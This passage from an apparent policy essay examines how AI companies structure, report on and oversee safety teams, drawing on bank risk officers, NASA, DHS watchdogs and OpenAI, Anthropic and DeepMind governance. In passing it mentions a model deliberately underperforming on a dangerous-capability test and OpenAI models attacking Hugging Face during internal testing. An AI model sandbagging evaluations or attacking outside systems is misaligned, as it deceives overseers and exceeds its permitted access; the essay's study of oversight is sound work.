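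OpenAI has better evidence for integration. In early August 2026, after the reported split of the Preparedness team, the company slowed its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold OpenAI itself called critical. Someone was evidently still assessing these abilities and could still affect a release. But this is only one decision, made within weeks of the change, and OpenAI has not said who made it.

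The best evidence that a company has integrated a safety team is that the same studies continue. Suppose a safety team runs 14 tests on every new model, and the company then spreads the team across its product groups. A year later, the board can count how many of the 14 tests the company still runs as carefully. If 13 continue and a better test has replaced the last one, the company has probably integrated the work. If only the five that product managers find useful continue, it has closed most of the team.

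The board should also ask who sets the researchers' tasks and how much of their time still goes on safety. Someone should remain responsible for judging overall risk, because a model can look acceptable to both the cybersecurity lead and the biology lead and still be too dangerous to release. It would also be a bad sign if unwelcome findings stopped.

Public statements rarely help with this. A Meta spokesman, Jon Carvill, said that former members of the Responsible AI team would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. That may well have been true, but he named no study that anyone could later look for.

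A team's work is hard to follow after a merger, as the case of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team shows. Miles Brundage and his team studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Brundage left by choice, partly to publish more freely, and wrote at the time that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready.

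Researchers can keep studying a subject while losing some of their freedom to reach certain conclusions about it. The team's economists continued to work on the same subject under the new chief economist. But Gizmodo reported that one researcher, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues as he left in 2025 that the economic research team had in effect become OpenAI's advocacy arm.

Brundage handed some of the other projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building the Mission Alignment team. OpenAI disbanded that team 16 months after creating it, and Achiam resigned in July 2026. The team's job is unclear. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quoted OpenAI's description of work to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The website Ftrain quotes a different wording of the same article, which describes a team that explained the company's mission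 to the public and to employees. Without an agreed list of the team's duties, outsiders could not check whether anyone had taken them over.

### The Homeland Security closures

The closest test in government came in 2025 at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), where Congress had created three offices to handle complaints. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigated alleged abuses by the department. One ombudsman helped people with visa and work permit problems, and another, created in 2019, covered immigration detention.

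The law described these duties in detail, as Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) explains. The detention ombudsman had to take complaints, inspect detention centres without warning and report to Congress. The statute entitled the ombudsman to "unfettered access" to facilities and records, and required the ombudsman to be independent of the department's agencies and officers. The immigration service had three months to respond formally to each recommendation from the other ombudsman. Congress had also set aside money specifically for all three offices in 2024.

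On March 21, 2025, DHS closed all three offices. It put nearly all the staff on leave and ordered them to do no work, so they could not even pass on hundreds of pending complaints. A spokesperson said the offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement", according to Democracy Forward, one of the groups whose lawyers challenged the closures. Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights and two other nonprofits sued in April, arguing that the department could not abolish offices that Congress required it to have.

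The judge held a hearing on May 23, the day more than 300 of the staff were due to lose their jobs. According to Public Citizen's *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*, she declined to stop the dismissals but ordered DHS to announce publicly that the offices remained open and would carry out their legal duties. DHS posted the notices on its website that evening.

Ten days later, Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Plaintiffs’ Status Report* (2025) described the staffing behind the notices. One full-time employee was working for the three offices, apart from contractors and three employees on loan who had just started. The acting heads of two of the offices had other full-time jobs in the department. DHS had advertised new posts, but its terms excluded the experienced people it had just dismissed. Its budget for the next year stated that it "eliminates" the detention ombudsman. This is the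 nonprofits' account in a lawsuit, though the budget and the job advertisements were public documents.

The civil rights office later directly investigated 3% of the civil rights complaints it received, down from 20%, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The Standing's *DHS shuts down the Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman* (2026) reports that the detention ombudsman's staff fell from more than 100 at the start of 2025 to about five by early 2026. DHS shut the office in May 2026, saying that Congress had closed it through a funding bill, but the bill did not mention the office (NOTUS's *DHS Shuts Down Its Immigration Detention Watchdog*). In January 2026, the nonprofits had asked for a final ruling and a permanent order that DHS perform the offices' duties. Public Citizen, which also represents them, lists no decision on that request.

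A statute that requires an office to exist does not guarantee that anyone works there. The lawsuit kept the offices open in name for a while but restored little of their work, partly because the court acted after the staff had stopped working and let the dismissals go ahead. The wording of the law may also have contributed. It entitled the civil rights officer to adequate "resources" without saying how much was adequate, and it referred to an "officer", not an office. DHS could fill that post with an official who already had another full-time job.

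### Rules against reorganisation

A company can name the safety function in its charter, its founding document. In the United States, amending a charter usually requires the approval of both directors and shareholders, so an executive cannot abolish the function by editing an internal policy. This is weak protection by itself, because a company can satisfy a clause such as "the company shall maintain a safety research function" with one employee.

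Such a clause would probably have changed nothing at Microsoft, because the Office of Responsible AI would have satisfied it. OpenAI could also have argued in July 2026 that its separate research leads met the requirement. The clause would have mattered at OpenAI only if it had required a single team responsible for an overall judgement of catastrophic risk.

A stronger rule would require a board vote and public notice before any major reorganisation. Executives would have to tell the directors who is moving, which studies will continue and who will run them. The company would then publish a version without trade secrets, perhaps 30 days before the change. The rule needs a numerical trigger, such as the loss of a quarter of the team's positions within a year, so that a company cannot shrink the team first and abolish it later. It should also apply when the company divides the team's research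 topics among other groups, because otherwise executives could avoid the vote by saying that the team still exists.

At Microsoft, this rule would have applied in October 2022, when most of the team still worked there, as well as the following March, when only seven people were left. Montgomery's superiors would have had to defend the October cut to the board. The board might well have approved it, since the pressure for speed came from the chief executive, but the public would have learned of it about five months earlier. At OpenAI, outsiders would have learned in advance from a notice whether the Preparedness team would continue and who would lead each part of its work. Instead, they learned of the change from a newspaper about two weeks later, and OpenAI then disputed the report.

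The most useful rule is probably a list of duties that must survive any merger. Each duty needs a named person responsible, a schedule and a minimum amount of work, because DHS showed how little an employer can do while claiming to perform a duty. The list should describe questions rather than methods, because a question like "Can this model help an amateur make a biological weapon?" will remain a good one for years, while any particular test for it may be obsolete in months. The board should review the list each year with the head of safety, and check six and twelve months after a merger that the work is still being done.

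Such a list would have required someone at Microsoft to keep studying the risks of new products built on OpenAI's models, as the ethics team was doing when the company abolished it. Product managers could still have ignored the advice. At OpenAI, one named person would have had to give the board an overall judgement of catastrophic risk before each major release. If OpenAI is right that the work continued without a break, it could have complied with almost no extra effort and given its critics a much better answer.

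These rules slow down reorganisation, and AI companies sometimes have good reasons to reorganise quickly. A team built to test chatbots may need a different structure once the company sells agents that work for days without supervision. If a change is urgent, the board can approve it immediately and publish the notice afterwards, provided the listed duties continue in the meantime. Moving two researchers to another group for a project should not need a vote, as long as the numerical trigger adds up such moves over the year.

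## Whom the team reports to

A safety team can keep its staff and duties and still report to a manager who wants the model released on schedule. That manager approves the team's work plan and can rank a test of how well the model deceives people last every quarter without ever refusing it. The manager also writes the appraisals that affect pay, and may describe a researcher who keeps finding problems as "difficult to work with".

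The manager also usually hears bad news first. With two days' warning, a manager can ask the team to recheck the result, prepare a reply, or give the chief executive a milder version before the researchers get a meeting. The manager can do all of this without ordering anyone to change the finding, and a researcher who expects such a response may write the milder version herself.

### Product, research, chief executive or board

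| The team's head reports to | What that person mainly wants | What the team gains | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product | Launches on time, and sales | Early news of plans, and quick fixes | Findings cost this manager the most |
| Head of research | More capable models | Access during training, and a manager who understands the work | The findings criticise this manager's own models |
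| Chief executive | The success of the whole company | Authority over every other manager | Nobody to turn to when the chief executive wants to launch |
| Board of directors | A company that makes money without a disaster | A way round the chief executive | Part-time directors who depend on others for information |

OpenAI chose a version of the second arrangement in July 2026, when it merged its safety and research teams under one leader. Reporting to research is probably better than reporting to product, because research leaders can judge the evidence themselves. But someone who has spent a year training a model usually wants it released. An impacts team should also not report to the head of communications or public policy, whose job is to protect the company's reputation.

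In internal auditing, the chief auditor has long reported "functionally" to the board and "administratively" to management, usually the chief executive. The board approves the audit plan and budget, hears the results, appoints and removes the chief auditor, and sets the auditor's pay. Management handles expense claims, office space and other daily business.

This arrangement suits a safety team well, but a company can abuse it by classifying important decisions as administrative. If the chief executive sets the head of safety's bonus, the reporting line to the board is mostly nominal.

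### Evidence from banks

Banks have a similar conflict. Traders and lenders earn bonuses on business that may later cause huge losses, and a chief risk officer is supposed to restrain them. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied whether banks with stronger risk officers lost less, using 72 listed US bank holding companies that together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

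They scored each bank for each year from 1994 to 2009 on an index with six parts. Four parts covered whether the bank had a risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two covered whether any independent member of the board committee that oversaw risk had worked in finance, and whether that committee met more often than average. A statistical method gave the most weight to the parts that tended to rise and fall together.

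The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The mean was 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average bank and one in the top sixth, its tail risk the next year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the method. For an average bank, that would mean a fall of about 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

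It is harder to show that the risk officers caused this, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in caution between banks. They also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The link held in both tests, but they still write that both explanations matter in practice and are very difficult to separate. The banks that did worst in 1998 did not strengthen their controls more than others afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change.

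Ellul and Yerramilli's study is often useful to people who argue for independent risk officers, but its main index does not record whom the officer reported to. Only an alternative version in the appendix includes reporting to the board, and its overall results are similar. The evidence is therefore mostly about the officer's rank and pay and the board's attentiveness. When these were separated, the board's oversight seemed to explain the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis, while the risk officer's relative pay was associated with higher profits.

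An early draft of *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2010) compared banks by whom their risk officer reported to. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose risk officer reported to the board did significantly better than others, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. The draft suggests that chief executives wanted growth, which raised their pay and prestige, and so treated risk differently from the officers under them.

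That is the result one would hope for, but it rests on very few banks. The figures in the published version by Aebi and colleagues (2012) imply that, of 85 banks, about seven had a risk officer who reported to the board and about six had one who reported to the chief executive. A few unusual banks could have produced the difference. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledge that other characteristics of the banks might explain it.

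The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows a better test of cause because it forced some banks to change their risk oversight. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below them.

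An earlier version of the study found that the new risk oversight posts and committees had no significant effect on risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a later version, which ran 120 variations of the analysis. The posts and committees were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the variations, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant change in the rest.

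The Act required the risk officer to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. But Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public filings whether the officers did, so their study tests the effect of having a risk officer more than the effect of whom the officer reports to. People should not be much reassured just because an AI company has appointed a chief safety officer or formed a safety committee.

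### NASA after the Columbia accident

NASA moved technical authority out of a project's chain of command after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. The shuttle broke up because foam had damaged a wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that the shuttle programme's managers were responsible for safety as well as cost and schedule, and that safety staff depended on the programme for money.

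The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior specialists. It soon changed the system so that the authority ran mainly through the engineering managers at its field centres. Engineers could then work on a project every day while answering to someone outside the project on technical questions, and a dispute could go up both chains of command as far as NASA's administrator.

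In 2017 GAO found that the separation had lapsed in the organisation managing NASA's new deep-space rocket and capsule. People with engineering and safety authority there also held programme jobs in the same areas. Busy managers had given both jobs to the same people, although no rule had abolished the separate reporting line. GAO recommended that NASA stop combining the roles.

It is unclear whether the new line made flights safer. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but NASA had also redesigned the fuel tank's foam and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit. The case is better evidence of how such a line weakens over time than of how many accidents it prevents.

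### Inspectors general and political appointees

A good formal reporting line can also fail because of the person who reports through it. Charles Edwards, acting inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security, had a legal right to report to Congress, but he was also seeking the permanent job. A Senate subcommittee found in 2014 that he had edited and delayed reports to accommodate department officials, some of them his friends, and had taken legal advice from the department's lawyer instead of his own office's.

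In *Political appointees as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness*, Hudak and Wallack (2016) begin with this case and then look for a wider pattern. Using figures from 2004 to 2014 for 19 large inspector general offices, they divided the money each office recovered or saved in a year by its budget. They then compared this return with the number of political appointees in the agency. Agencies with more appointees had lower returns, and the link was strongest for Senate-confirmed appointees.

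According to Brookings' *Political appointees harm the integrity and efficiency of government*, the average watchdog office returned 13 times its budget. The office at the Department of Education, the most politicised agency in the sample, returned six times its budget. But agencies vary a lot in how much money there is to recover. The watchdog at the Department of Housing and Urban Development had the third highest return, even though the department's leadership was the third most politicised. The tax authority's leadership was among the least politicised, but its watchdog returned less than twice its budget.

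The measure also leaves out anything without a monetary value, such as a report that stops an unsafe practice. The offices had very similar reporting lines, so the study can't show whether one kind works better than another. At most, it shows that the same reporting line may work less well when more people around the watchdog have a political reason to obstruct it. Kempf and Cabrera's counts of audits and investigations also varied with politics, which makes this more plausible.

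Hudak and Wallack also expected appointees to have more effect on small offices. When they divided the offices by number of staff, the link was stronger in the larger ones. When they then divided them by staff relative to agency size, the link was much stronger in the understaffed offices, more than four times as strong for Senate-confirmed appointees. The second comparison makes more sense, since 100 auditors can watch a small agency better than a huge one, but the result deserves less trust because it appeared only on the second attempt.

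### Whether a separate team is told less and heeded less

The main objection to a separate reporting line is that people who work apart from the engineers are told less and listened to less. Companies also use this argument to justify merging safety teams into product groups.

The experience of the inspectors general supports the first half of this objection. According to Hudak and Wallack, 47 of the 72 wrote to Congress in August 2014 that agencies were refusing, delaying or restricting access to documents. The inspectors general had a legal right to those documents, so a corporate safety team with a weaker right should expect at least as much trouble.

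The second half, about influence, has weaker support. NASA's engineers worked inside the shuttle programme but didn't get the images they asked for. Risk managers at banks were also part of ordinary management but had little influence. Before the financial crisis, according to Aebi and colleagues, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief and had no influence on strategy. They also cite a survey of 500 senior managers involved in risk management at banks, 76% of whom felt that their organisations still looked down on risk as a support function.

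Risk officers who gain influence may not make a bank more cautious. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some banks where risk managers wanted to be an expert voice in major business decisions, and others where they wanted to build risk into how the bank measured performance. But in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply after banks appointed chief risk officers. They argue that the officers arrived aiming to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and so favoured the derivatives.

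In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell adds that having a risk officer may have made other managers less careful. Neither explanation is easy to prove, since banks that planned to buy more derivatives had a good reason to hire a risk officer first. Still, both problems could arise at an AI company. A head of safety who wants to be invited to product meetings may learn to bring good news, and engineers may test less carefully because they assume the safety team will catch what they miss.

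Where safety researchers work and who evaluates them are separate decisions. The objection is a strong reason to put the researchers near the engineers, but a weak reason to have the engineers' manager evaluate them.

### Researchers in product teams who answer elsewhere

Many organisations place specialists in a project but have someone outside it appraise them, as NASA does with its engineers. Suppose six of the eleven members of an AI company's safety team sit with product groups. They attend the groups' meetings, see early versions of the models and help with safeguards. The head of safety still sets their main tasks, decides their ratings and recommends their pay. The product manager can comment on their work in writing but cannot rate it.

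The company needs a rule about who hears of a serious finding first. The simplest is to send it to the product manager and the head of safety at the same time, in the same words. The product manager can then start on a fix immediately, and nobody can soften the finding on its way up. If the two disagree, they should have a few days to settle the matter before it goes to the chief executive, and the head of safety should be free to take it from there to the board.

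Placing six of the safety researchers in product groups has its own weaknesses. After a year of working closely with a product group, a researcher may care more about its approval than about a rating from someone outside it. Moving the researchers to a different group every 12 to 18 months would help, though each move loses some of the knowledge they have built up. The five researchers who stay in the central team should run the final tests, because the other six helped to build the safeguards. A product manager can also quietly stop inviting a researcher to meetings, so the head of safety should ask each of the six every month what they were left out of.

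The arrangement works only if the head of safety also has an independent reporting line. If the head reports to the product chief, the six researchers indirectly do too.

### Internal audit at AI companies

Some proposals would give AI companies a separate audit function that reports directly to the board. Jonas Schuett argued in 2024 that internal audit could cover risks that tests of a model miss, but he warned that real independence would be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes a process in which a chief audit executive would propose a plan based on the company's largest risks, the board would approve it, and the auditors would report their results to the board.

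The auditors could work at three levels, checking whether tests of a dangerous ability reflect what the model does, whether the company's systems would detect misuse or the theft of a model, and whether the right people made the release decision with the right information. The first kind of audit costs the most and goes out of date fastest. The last is cheap and lasts longer, but it can falsely reassure people. The proposal's example is Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented security policies in 2017 but failed to fix known weaknesses that attackers then used.

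The company could hire its own auditors, bring in an outside firm, or do both. Staff auditors know the systems and keep secrets inside the company, but outsiders may say that the company is auditing itself. An outside firm looks more independent, unless it also hopes to sell the company consulting. The proposal favours keeping the chief audit executive on staff and bringing in specialists for particular audits, which seems right for companies with such valuable secrets.

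Timing is a harder problem. High-risk areas in other industries are usually audited once a year, but the proposal puts major AI releases about 110 days apart, so a yearly audit would miss most of them. The proposal would add reviews lasting six to eight weeks after incidents or sudden changes, and automatic checks of some systems. Even six weeks may be too slow for a launch that is ten days away. Audits are better suited to checking whether the company followed its rules over the past year than to stopping a particular release.

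Auditors also do a different job from safety researchers. They compare what a company does with a standard, such as its own safety policy, while researchers look for dangers that no standard yet covers. If the policy requires a test of whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, an auditor would check whether the company ran the test properly and whether the result reached the person who approved the release. A researcher would check whether the test measures that ability accurately, and might discover that the model deliberately does badly on it.

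A company therefore cannot replace its safety team with auditors, though auditors could help protect the team. Each year, they could check whether the team's reports reached the board unchanged and whether anyone cut a study after an unwelcome result. They could also audit the safety team itself, since its members may be as biased toward their own tests as engineers are toward their own models.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage the largest risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Each company decides who does the assessment, so a company could comply without an internal audit function.

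### Moving the watchdog out of the organisation

The most extreme way to make a watchdog's reporting line independent is to move the watchdog to another institution. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* argues that Congress should consider this after the 2025 dismissals of inspectors general. Their job of investigating and informing Congress is closer to Congress's own work than to running an agency. Congress set a precedent in 1921, when it took the government's auditing away from Treasury officials and created GAO, with a head whom the president could not dismiss. President Wilson had vetoed an earlier version of the law because of that restriction, and President Hoover tried to dismantle GAO in 1932, but it survived.

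The Supreme Court's decision in Slaughter's case has strengthened the argument for moving inspectors general out of the executive branch, because for-cause protection there is now much harder to defend. But they would lose some of their powers if they moved. The Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive powers, so inspectors general might have to stop making arrests and carrying out search warrants. They could also lose their direct access to agency records, which now lets them search an agency's cloud systems without waiting for officials to send files. Just Security argues that the attacks on the offices are still a strong reason to move them.

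An AI company could transfer its safety team to an outside organisation with its own board and money. The chief executive could then no longer appraise, underpay or reassign the researchers. But they would have to ask the company for each model and training record, and the company could decide how quickly to answer. They would probably not hear about a model until the company chose to tell them. That is too much access to give up for the whole team, because some dangers appear during training, when only people inside the company can see them. A company can get most of the benefit by keeping the researchers inside, giving the team's head direct access to the board, and letting outsiders check the most important results.

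## Board and trust oversight of safety at AI companies

The chief executive may still overrule a head of safety who can go directly to the board if the directors cannot intervene, or if they learn of the problem only after the launch. Even the power to dismiss the chief executive may not be enough. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

OpenAI relies on a committee of directors to oversee safety, Anthropic on a trust that chooses directors, and Google DeepMind on councils led by its own senior staff.

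### How a finding reaches OpenAI's committee

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI finds that an unreleased model can break into well-protected networks by itself. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, staff put the test results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can ask for deeper tests before deciding whether the model has crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. If it has, staff describe the planned protections in a second report. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger protections.

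The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and determines how much remaining risk to accept. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group, since the policy expressly denies the group any power to "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, oversees leadership. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

The chief executive or the designee also appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described an earlier version of the policy, under which the chief executive consulted the board about these appointments. The 2025 version doesn't mention consultation, and it still gives members no protection against removal. Caputo objected that directors need information to stand up to a chief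 executive but were getting it from groups the chief executive controlled, and this objection still holds.

OpenAI gave the committee its present form in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership briefs the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee also has "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, but the announcement does not specify who picks those representatives or whether executives attend.

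An unwelcome result can therefore be softened several times before a director sees it, even if nobody lies. The advisory group may conclude that the model falls just short of a threshold, and leadership may then describe the matter as settled. OpenAI could easily copy the rule against editing reports by inspectors general by sending the committee each Capabilities Report on the day the advisory group receives it.

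An impacts team's work may not enter this process. Under the policy, OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. The policy counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A finding that heavy users of a chatbot grow lonelier would not qualify. OpenAI also removed persuasion risks from the policy in 2025 and now handles them through other rules.

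The committee's control over the policy itself is unclear. In 2024 OpenAI promised a single safety framework that the committee would approve. Under the 2025 policy, the advisory group recommends whether to make a change and leadership decides. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. It refers readers to the 2025 policy for how the company decides on releases. If the framework changes materially, executives must present the changes to the committee "for oversight", which is weaker than needing its approval.

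### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and they obtained 20 commitments from it in return. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new company, a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation makes profits for shareholders but also has a stated public purpose.

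The most important commitment for a safety team is that a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

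Other commitments concern the committee's independence and its means of doing the job:

- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may observe its meetings.
- Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the foundation's board.
- The company must give the foundation staff and resources free of charge, and access to its research, models and employees.
- The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year.
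- Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's offices every quarter, and members of a foundation board committee twice a year.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, which would have left the foundation with no control over safety. This is a meaningful concession because the coalition had campaigned against the restructuring. The statement also said that a fuller description of the committee's powers apparently exists only in an unpublished document from September 2024.

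The foundation's control of the company is also limited. Other shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The foundation will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this will bias the committee towards speed. The concern is reasonable for the foundation as an institution, but probably weaker for individual committee members, who would not own those shares.

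The power to halt releases also does little about dangers that arise before release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. The committee can require "mitigation measures", which may well cover testing, but OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security" in these commitments.

### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that the committee had caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the trial transcript in a review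 of OpenAI's first ten months under the new structure.

Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a charter, because he was under oath and described things the committee had done. But he was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that barely affected the business. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait that lets a competitor launch first would both count as delays.

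Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that the committee can do its job with the people it has. Its members are part-time directors, and the review found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to run its grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

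The agreement that governs the company's support for the committee is not public, so the company may be lending it staff without announcing it. Borrowed employees would be better than none, but they would have to return to working for the managers whose work they had examined.

The review also criticised the overlap between the two boards. In early September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July run financial firms that are OpenAI customers.

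Overseers can be ineffective if they are too isolated to know the company's plans. Directors who sit on both boards know those plans, but they are also responsible for the company's profits. Kolter's right to observe company board meetings gives him much of the same knowledge without that responsibility. More directors could have the same arrangement.

The review criticized OpenAI for not yet having named the second foundation-only director, who was due by late October. But on September 9, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, announced that he was taking the seat and joining the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

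The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company, calls this appointment the bare minimum, because only two of 11 foundation directors now have no duties to the company. That is true of the full board, but the appointment changes the committee more. The committee had four members in 2024. If the other three still serve alongside Kolter, it now has five members, two of whom are not on the company's board. One of those two has spent years studying whether AI systems can deceive their developers. The evidence from banks modestly supports having such expertise on a board committee.

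After Christiano's appointment, it was still unclear what the committee knew about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs in the preceding weeks. In a letter to Altman on September 9, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. Directors at any AI company could usefully ask both questions after an incident.

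The committee also faced a difficult decision about Astra, the model that OpenAI had slowed over its hacking abilities before launching it in early September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold. The April 2025 policy required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate protections, but did not describe them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August and began preparing a new version of the policy. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising protections it had promised to define in advance.

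If executives write the protections while a finished model is waiting for release, the committee has no earlier standard to hold them to. Its members must then judge a new technical plan under time pressure, with help mainly from the people who wrote it.

OpenAI could answer some of these questions in its annual mission report. It had not published the first one when the coalition finished its review in September, and the report was due around the end of October. Not For Private Gain asked that it describe the committee's staff, with numbers, and disclose when the committee had used its authority. Even a short table listing each request for delay, the reason for it and its length in days would make Kolter's testimony much easier to assess.

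### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. Caputo notes that lawyers and law professors designed it, and that its members have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under the 2023 design, the number of directors it elects would grow to a majority of the board within four years.

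The trust cannot stop a release directly. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided on releases and then informed the board and the trust. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Trustees who objected to a release would have had to persuade the directors, or replace enough of them to overrule the chief executive. That would probably take too long if the launch were ten days away.

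The trust is better suited to conflicts that develop slowly. A chief executive who deprived the safety team of resources over two years would eventually face a board that the trust had mostly chosen. Its early choices included Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Both know how to supervise executives, but neither is a safety researcher, so they would need someone else to explain a worrying test result.

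The trustees of Anthropic's trust serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the chief executive does not choose them. Most changes to the trust's rules need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without it. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic described this shareholder power as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement.

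A failsafe is sensible for an untested institution because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise damage the company and nobody could stop them. But it gives the final decision to the people who would lose the most money from a long safety delay. Shareholders are unlikely to organise a supermajority over a minor dispute, but they might well do so if the trust's directors blocked the company's most valuable product for a year.

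The 2024 policy gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer and planned a route to the board for complaints about that officer's conduct, but it created no route to the trustees. The anonymous channel covered only breaches, so a researcher who believed the company was following the policy but that the policy was too weak could not use it to raise that concern. OpenAI's equivalent channel is slightly wider because it also covers concerns about how the company implements its policy.

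### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no outside body like OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust. DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils instead. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. In 2025 its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's work on responsibility. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led a separate AGI Safety Council that focuses on extreme risks. Under the company's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a response plan when a model reaches an early-warning level for a dangerous ability. One or more of these councils, or a similar council at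 Google, then reviews and approves the plan.

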